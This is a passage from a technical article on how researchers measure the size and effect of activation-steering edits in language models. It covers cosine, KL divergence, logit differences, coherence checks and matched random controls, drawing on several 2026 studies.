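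Researchers can check whether an edit leaves the normal range by reporting where the steered activation falls among unsteered ones along the steering direction v. If 1 per cent of ordinary tokens reach the steered value, the edit is within the normal range in that direction, whatever its z-score. The combination of values can still be unusual, for example when steering turns on a feature for pizza in a text about tax law.

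### Large shifts in directions that later layers ignore

A large standardised shift may have almost no effect if later layers do not use the direction of v. Suppose activations have norm 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1 along v. An edit of length 1 in that direction is a shift of ten standard deviations. If every later weight row is perpendicular to v, the edit affects later layers only through normalisation, which shrinks the rest of the vector by about 0.005 per cent. The spread along v may even be small because the model does not use that direction.

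The standardised shift measures how far the edit moves an activation from ordinary ones along v, but a large shift can have a small or a large effect on later layers. In a trained model, these layers probably respond to almost every direction, because each feed-forward step usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. They may plausibly respond only weakly to some directions, however. An unusually large shift could also have an unusually large effect, since such inputs were rare in training.

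*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) provides evidence that response and size can come apart. For a small extra step t along a direction u of length one, the change in a loss that measures the target behaviour is approximately

t (g · u) + ½ t² (uᵀHu)

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the steering vector and H, which the paper calls the steering Hessian, holds its second derivatives. A direction is sharp if uᵀHu is large and flat if it is small. Steering along sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition.

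The paper then removed the sharp component from ordinary steering vectors. In typical settings this shortened them by less than 3 per cent and left a cosine above 0.974 with the original vector, so the removed part was at most about 23 per cent as long as the whole. Yet the curvature along the steering vector fell by a median factor of 4 and by as much as 12, and the corrected vectors did better at open-ended generation in all 25 conditions tested. A flat direction can still affect the model, because if the loss changes in a straight line along u, its curvature is zero however steep the line is.

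## Measuring the edit by its effect on later layers and outputs

Dividing the edit's size by a better denominator still measures the change only at the edited layer. Researchers can instead compare the steered and unsteered runs by their activations at a later layer, their next-token probabilities, their scores for two chosen tokens, or their finished text. Comparisons further from the edit are closer to what a reader would notice, but they make it harder to tell how the edit caused the difference.

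### Change at a later layer

Let h_ℓ and h′_ℓ be the residual-stream vectors at a later layer ℓ in the unsteered and steered runs, with both runs reading the same text. The relative change is

‖h′_ℓ − h_ℓ‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖

At the edited layer, this ratio is the relative edit length ρ. If it grows from 0.05 there to 0.40 ten layers later, the layers in between have amplified the edit. If it shrinks to 0.01, either those layers have cancelled most of the edit or the stream has grown so long that the edit is a small part of it.

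This ratio has the same fault as ρ, because a shared mean or a few large coordinates can make up most of the length of h_ℓ. It also includes changes that have no effect on what the remaining layers compute. Even after the last layer, a change affects the model's predictions only if it alters the state's dot products with the output embeddings.

The change that matters may appear at later tokens as well as later layers. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, steered Llama-3.1-70B along a direction that separates repetitive text from varied text, and along four directions perpendicular to it. They tracked the state's position along the repetition direction in 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature. The change in how much the text repeated itself correlated at 0.842 with the change in this position at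 later tokens, but at only 0.199 with the immediate change in position.

The design probably exaggerates this contrast. A perpendicular push hardly moves the state along the repetition direction at first. At later tokens, the state's position along that direction also partly reflects repetition already in the text, so it is not an independent predictor.

### Next-token probabilities

KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit. If the unsteered model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the steered model gives it qᵢ, then

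KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

with one term for every token in the vocabulary. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the edit and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 after it. Then

KL = 0.6 ln 2 + 0.3 ln ½ + 0.1 ln 1 ≈ 0.21 nats

KL divergence depends on the order of p and q. If an edit raises one word's probability from 0.01 to 0.20 and lowers the only alternative from 0.99 to 0.80, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.18 but KL(q ‖ p) is 0.43. Researchers use both orders, so they have to state which one they used.

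KL includes every change in probability, which is its advantage over measures that follow only a few chosen words. But it does not take meaning into account:

| Change in the next word | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big" gives way to "large" | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.76 |
| "Yes" gives way to "no" | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 |

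The first change barely alters the sentence, while the second reverses the answer of a model that always picks the likeliest word.

Like one minus the cosine, KL shrinks quickly as an edit gets smaller. If an edit changes the logits by small amounts δᵢ, KL is about half the variance of δ, weighted by the probabilities p. Halving a small change in the logits therefore cuts KL to about a quarter.

Researchers usually average KL over many tokens of a fixed text, which can hide large changes at a few positions. If 99 tokens have a KL of zero and one has a KL of 2, the average is only 0.02. Reporting a high percentile alongside the average makes such positions easier to notice.

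A large KL does not show that steering had its intended effect either, because much of the KL may be noise. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes a disproportionate share of the gap between steered and unsteered probabilities to the sharp component of the steering vector, although removing that component barely changed the vector's direction. In a jailbreaking experiment, sharp directions disrupted control whether steering pushed towards the behaviour or away from it.

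### The difference between two logits

A logit difference follows two chosen tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", and ignores the rest. If z and z′ are the logits before and after the edit, the effect is

(z′_Yes − z′_No) − (z_Yes − z_No)

This is also the change in the log odds of "Yes" against "No", so an effect of 2.2 makes the odds about nine times higher. Unlike KL, the logit difference has a sign, so it shows whether the edit pushed the model in the intended direction.

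A score that compares the probabilities of two chosen words can rise without any change in what the model writes. If each word has a probability of 0.01 per cent, making one of them nine times as likely still leaves it below 0.1 per cent. The chosen words may also be a poor measure of the behaviour in longer answers.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on 60 per cent of questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is +1. Braun and colleagues found that steering raised the average logit difference with all seven of their prompt styles, but lowered it for 29 to 43 per cent of the samples. In the six sets of questions that were hardest to steer, it lowered the logit difference for about half the samples, and the average effect was negative with some prompt styles.

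### Behaviour in generated text

The most direct measure is how often a behaviour appears when the model generates text freely. This captures the effects of repeating the edit at every token and of the model's earlier output on what it generates next. It requires a rule for recognising the behaviour, enough samples for a reliable rate, and a check that the text is still coherent, so that repeating "we we we" is not counted as adopting a collective voice.

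Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common coherence checks can fail badly. Their loop detector flags very short texts, a word repeated at least six times in a row, and long runs of one character. They compared it with lexical diversity (distinct words divided by total words), measured relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. One strong edit on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct triggered no loop warnings, but the model kept reusing phrases, which lowered its diversity to 0.35 of the baseline.

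The diversity measure also misses some failures. After another edit, diversity was 1.17 times the baseline, although the loop detector flagged 54.2 per cent of the texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model. This measure caught some nonsense that the loop detector missed, but a list of disconnected words separated by commas scored well because such a list is easy to predict. A real change of voice scored poorly because it was unexpected. They did not have people rate the texts, so none of these checks has been calibrated against human judgement.

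### Same geometry, different text

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also made the most direct comparison between raw cosine and generated text. They compared edits with nearly the same norm ratio and cosine, so a difference in the text had to come from something else. They used features from sparse autoencoders to steer Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it at layer 20 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 19. Three of their six prompts were open questions, such as what question fascinates the model. The others asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

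In Qwen, they used features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The single edit added a multiple of the philosophy direction, and the joint edit added the same multiple of the sum of all three directions. That sum has length 1.91, so a joint coefficient of −500 gives an edit of length 955. A negative coefficient suppresses a feature and a positive one amplifies it. Their before-and-after geometry probe gave these averages over the prompt's tokens:

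| Coefficient | Cosine, single | Norm ratio, single | Cosine, joint | Norm ratio, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,500 | 0.49 | 2.07 | 0.27 | 3.56 |
| −1,000 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 2.48 |
| −500 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| +500 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| +1,000 | 0.65 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 2.56 |

The single edit at −1,000 and the joint edit at −500 have almost the same geometry. As a third condition, the researchers added 50 random directions at −1,000, which matched the geometry of both edits. They then searched the outputs for placeholder text, such as a recipe with invented codes instead of ingredients and quantities.

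| Edit | Norm ratio | Cosine | Outputs with placeholders | Loop detector | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Single, −1,000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random, −1,000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the joint edit is 4.8 to 18.7 per cent, while the interval for random directions has an upper limit of 0.54 per cent. Most of the six random cases were also false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference between the joint and single edits is less certain because their intervals overlap slightly.

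Four of the joint edit's seven placeholder texts were recipes, so the overall rate depends on the choice of prompts. On the recipe prompt alone, the joint edit produced placeholder text in 4 of 12 outputs, compared with 2 of 400 for random edits. Random edits also cut diversity by a third, but their outputs were usually still recognisable answers to the task.

To check whether suppressing any three features at once would produce placeholders, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested five other sets of three with nearly the same combined length. None of the 360 outputs from these sets contained placeholders, but the loop detector flagged 8.3 to 54.2 per cent of outputs, depending on the set. Edits of nearly the same length therefore damaged the text in different ways.

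The other two models gave similar results, with some exceptions. In Gemma, a joint edit at +200 and random edits of the same length both had a cosine similarity of 0.81. On the practical tasks, the loop detector flagged 58.3 per cent of the joint outputs and 1.7 per cent of the random ones. When the researchers reversed the edits, the rates were 2.8 per cent for the joint edit and 5.0 per cent for the random ones, so the reversed joint edit was no worse than random edits. In Llama, suppressing the features cut diversity to about 0.3 of the baseline, whether the edit used one feature or three, while random edits of similar length left it at 0.90.

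These results show that raw cosine and norm ratio together do not determine an edit's effect on the text. But cosines of 0.64 and 0.81 are far from one, so these are not cases where a cosine check wrongly classified an edit as small.

### A change of voice in Gemma

A weaker edit from the same study comes closer. Gemma usually opened its answers to the introspective questions with a disclaimer about being a language model. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed a single feature for such disclaimers, Gemma began to write as "we". They counted an answer as written this way if its first three sentences contained at least two words such as "we" or "our", and more of these than of "I" or "my". Each rate comes from 36 answers. The last two columns are calculated, not measured, and give the cosine for a token with the stated norm, assuming a perpendicular edit.

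| Coefficient | Disclaimers | "We" voice | Cosine at norm 772 | Cosine at norm 470 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 1 | 1 |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

At −200, diversity was 0.98 of the baseline and the loop detector flagged nothing, so the change of voice was not a side effect of broken text. Reversing the sign of an edit keeps its length the same and, if the edit is perpendicular to the original activation, the cosine similarity too. But at +200, the "we" voice disappeared and disclaimers were as common as before.

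The mean norm over Gemma's prompt tokens was 772, which gives the cosine of 0.97 at −200. For Qwen, where the mean norm was 1,577, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.95 for an edit of length 500, but the probe measured 0.85.

A few tokens with very large norms can explain the gap, but the angle of the steering vector cannot. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to any activation, and at −1,000 they gave the same cosine as the single feature. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, 19 with norm 800 and one with norm 16,340. The mean is again 1,577, but an edit rotates the activations of the 19 ordinary tokens much further than the mean suggests. Each cell below gives the norm ratio followed by the cosine.

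| Coefficient | Every token has norm 1,577 | One token in 20 is very long | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 1.05, 0.95 | 1.17, 0.86 | 1.17, 0.85 |
| −1,000 | 1.18, 0.84 | 1.57, 0.64 | 1.57, 0.64 |
| −1,500 | 1.38, 0.72 | 2.07, 0.50 | 2.07, 0.49 |

The second model fits all three edits closely. It is also consistent with the researchers' figure of about 840 for the mean norm of the tokens Qwen generates, and with the massive activations that Shi and colleagues found at the first token of other Qwen3 models. Other mixtures of tokens with large and small norms could also fit, and we would need the norm of each token to tell which mixture is right.

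Gemma shows the same discrepancy. Random edits of length 345 gave a norm ratio of 1.24 and a cosine of 0.81, which implies a typical norm of about 470. The cosine at −200 was therefore probably nearer 0.92 than 0.97. In Llama, the probe implies a typical norm of about 13, but the mean was 35. An edit of length 10 would then have a cosine of only about 0.8, rather than the 0.96 calculated from the mean.

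None of the steering studies described so far provides a direct counterexample to the cosine check, because none both measured a cosine above 0.98 at the steered layer and found a clear change in behaviour. Gemma at −100 comes closest, with the "we" voice rising from 5.6 to 86.1 per cent at a calculated cosine of about 0.98. In Aparin and Gaintseva's study, the edits with a calculated cosine of about 0.995 changed task scores by less than two points.

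### Similar success from different edits

Two edits can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after each move in a sequence. Each state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They found 16 directions at layer 12 that carried this bit. When they edited the activation along those directions as if the bit had the opposite value, the written text stayed the same.

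In 80 per cent of cases, the model then applied the next move to the edited state. Edits along 16 random directions had this effect only about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which shows that the edit had given the model a state to work from and had not just favoured a particular answer.

They compared this with a function vector, a steering vector built by averaging the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. The function vector produced the intended next state on 64.3 per cent of new examples, but it was 2.19 times as long as the first edit, and the median cosine between the two edits was 0.254. Between 5.7 and 13.4 per cent of its squared length lay along the 16 directions. The success rate alone would not show these differences. However, the comparison at the edited layer cannot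 rule out that later layers turn the function vector into a change along those directions.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors on two language tasks, with 64 new prompts for each. Qwen's task was to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama's was to translate English words into Spanish. The prompts contained worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 equals the average gain from replacing the last token's state with the state from a correct prompt at the edited layer and every later layer.

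| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with the one from a correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shortened to the length of that replacement | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Four other directions at the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At their usual lengths, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Inserting the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer had almost no effect, so the function vectors did not work by recreating that state.

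Comparing the function vector with other directions of the same length shows why a control is necessary. In Llama, only the function vector for the task had much effect. In Qwen, three other directions, taken from activations or from another task, did better than the intended vector, and only the random direction was clearly weaker. Without these comparisons, the score of 0.544 would look like evidence that the vector carried information specific to verb tense.

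Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned it into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived. The task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late, at depths where the comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer. This test shows how long the model continues to depend on the added vector, which the size of the change at a later layer does not show.

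### When cosine and KL disagree

Researchers sometimes apply cosine similarity to the logits, which are closer to the output, but it does not reliably track changes in the output probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit turns (3, 1, 0) into (8, 6, 5) and lowers the cosine to 0.85, yet the probabilities stay the same. Doubling the original logits leaves the cosine at exactly one but makes the most likely token more likely, with a KL divergence of 0.21 nats.

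In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on multiple-choice questions. They wrote two prompts for each question, one asking for the correct option and one asking for the wrong ones, and ended both with the same extra token, which the model had never seen in training. They then swapped that token's residual-stream vector between the two prompts over a range of layers. The table shows their results for Qwen-2.5-7B. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine between the logits before and after the swap, and a tenth of the examples had distances above the 90th percentile.

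| Layers swapped | Mean cosine distance | 90th percentile | Mean KL | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 0.130 | 0.275 | 1.634 | 6.832 |
| 13–15 | 0.108 | 0.295 | 1.000 | 3.745 |
| 11–20 | 0.108 | 0.257 | 1.487 | 6.253 |
| 25–28 | 0.131 | 0.275 | 1.636 | 6.832 |

Layers 13–15 and 11–20 tie on mean cosine distance, but mean KL is about 50 per cent higher for layers 11–20. At the 90th percentile, layers 13–15 have the largest cosine distance of all four ranges but the smallest KL. The best range for avoiding extreme changes therefore depends on the measure. The ranges also differ in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

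A mean KL of 1.487 is large, but swapping layers 11–20 raised Qwen's accuracy on two sets of exam questions by only one to three percentage points. The small gain is plausible because the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and different opening words can lead to the same option. Some answers also changed from right to wrong, which partly offset those that changed from wrong to right.

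In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues steered Qwen in the usual way, without the extra token. They built a direction from the difference between correct and incorrect answer letters, scaled it to length one and subtracted it at the last position before the answer. When they made this edit at layer 20, the model still answered 83.9 per cent of 1,015 medical questions correctly. An edit of the same length at layer 17 reduced accuracy to 25.8 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

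An edit of length one leaves a raw cosine above 0.98 whenever the activation is longer than about 5. The paper does not report the activation norms, but *Hard or Just Unreached?* reports a norm of 86 at one layer of a smaller model in the same family. The cosine at layer 17 was therefore probably very close to one. If a measurement confirmed that, this would be a stronger counterexample than Gemma's change of voice.

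### Reporting one edit

A report on an edit can include both the measures at the steered layer and the effects on the output. A matched-geometry control uses a second vector with the same length as v and the same dot product with h, so both edits have the same norm ratio and raw cosine. If the two vectors also have the same dot product with μ, the centered cosine matches too. Researchers can build such a vector at each token by keeping the part of v in the plane of h and μ and replacing the rest with a random vector of the same length as the part removed, perpendicular to that plane. When v is nearly perpendicular to both h and μ, a single random vector of v's length, used at every token, works nearly as well.

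The invented edit from the previous section has length 10 at a layer where activations have 4,096 coordinates, norm 100, and a typical distance of 33.3 from their mean. In this example, the researchers generate 200 answers without steering, 200 with it, and 100 with each of 20 random controls. They also measure KL(p ‖ q) on a fixed set of unsteered texts.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Controls |
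|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Raw cosine | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Centered cosine | 1 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Relative edit length | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Shift along the edit's own direction | 0 | 6 standard deviations | About 19 |
| Mean KL | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 90th percentile of KL | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Answers with the target behaviour | 12 of 200 (6%) | 88 of 200 (44%) | 140 of 2,000 (7%) |
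| Diversity relative to unsteered text | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Answers that readers judged incoherent | 1% | 3% | 2% |

This edit raised the rate of the behaviour from 6 to 44 per cent, although the raw cosine alone would make it seem to have done almost nothing. Random edits with the same cosines left the rate at 7 per cent, so the increase came from the direction of v and not from the size of the disturbance. If the random edits had raised the rate to 40 per cent, little of the increase could be attributed to the steering vector, even though the steered results would be the same.

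The 95 per cent interval for the steered rate runs from 37 to 51 per cent if the 200 answers are independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so researchers who use only a few prompts should resample whole prompts to calculate the interval. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for one rate of 87.5 per cent, and the interval widened from between 79.4 and 92.7 per cent to between 77.1 and 96.9 per cent. Researchers should also choose the layer and coefficient on separate prompts, as Raj did, because the strongest of many trial edits will usually look weaker on new prompts.

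The controls have the same length as the edit, but activations vary less along a random direction than along v, so that length amounts to about 19 standard deviations for a control and 6 for the edit. Random directions are also a weak baseline, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2. A second set of controls, built from differences between ordinary activations and scaled to the same length, would show whether v has a larger effect than other directions in which the model's activations naturally vary.
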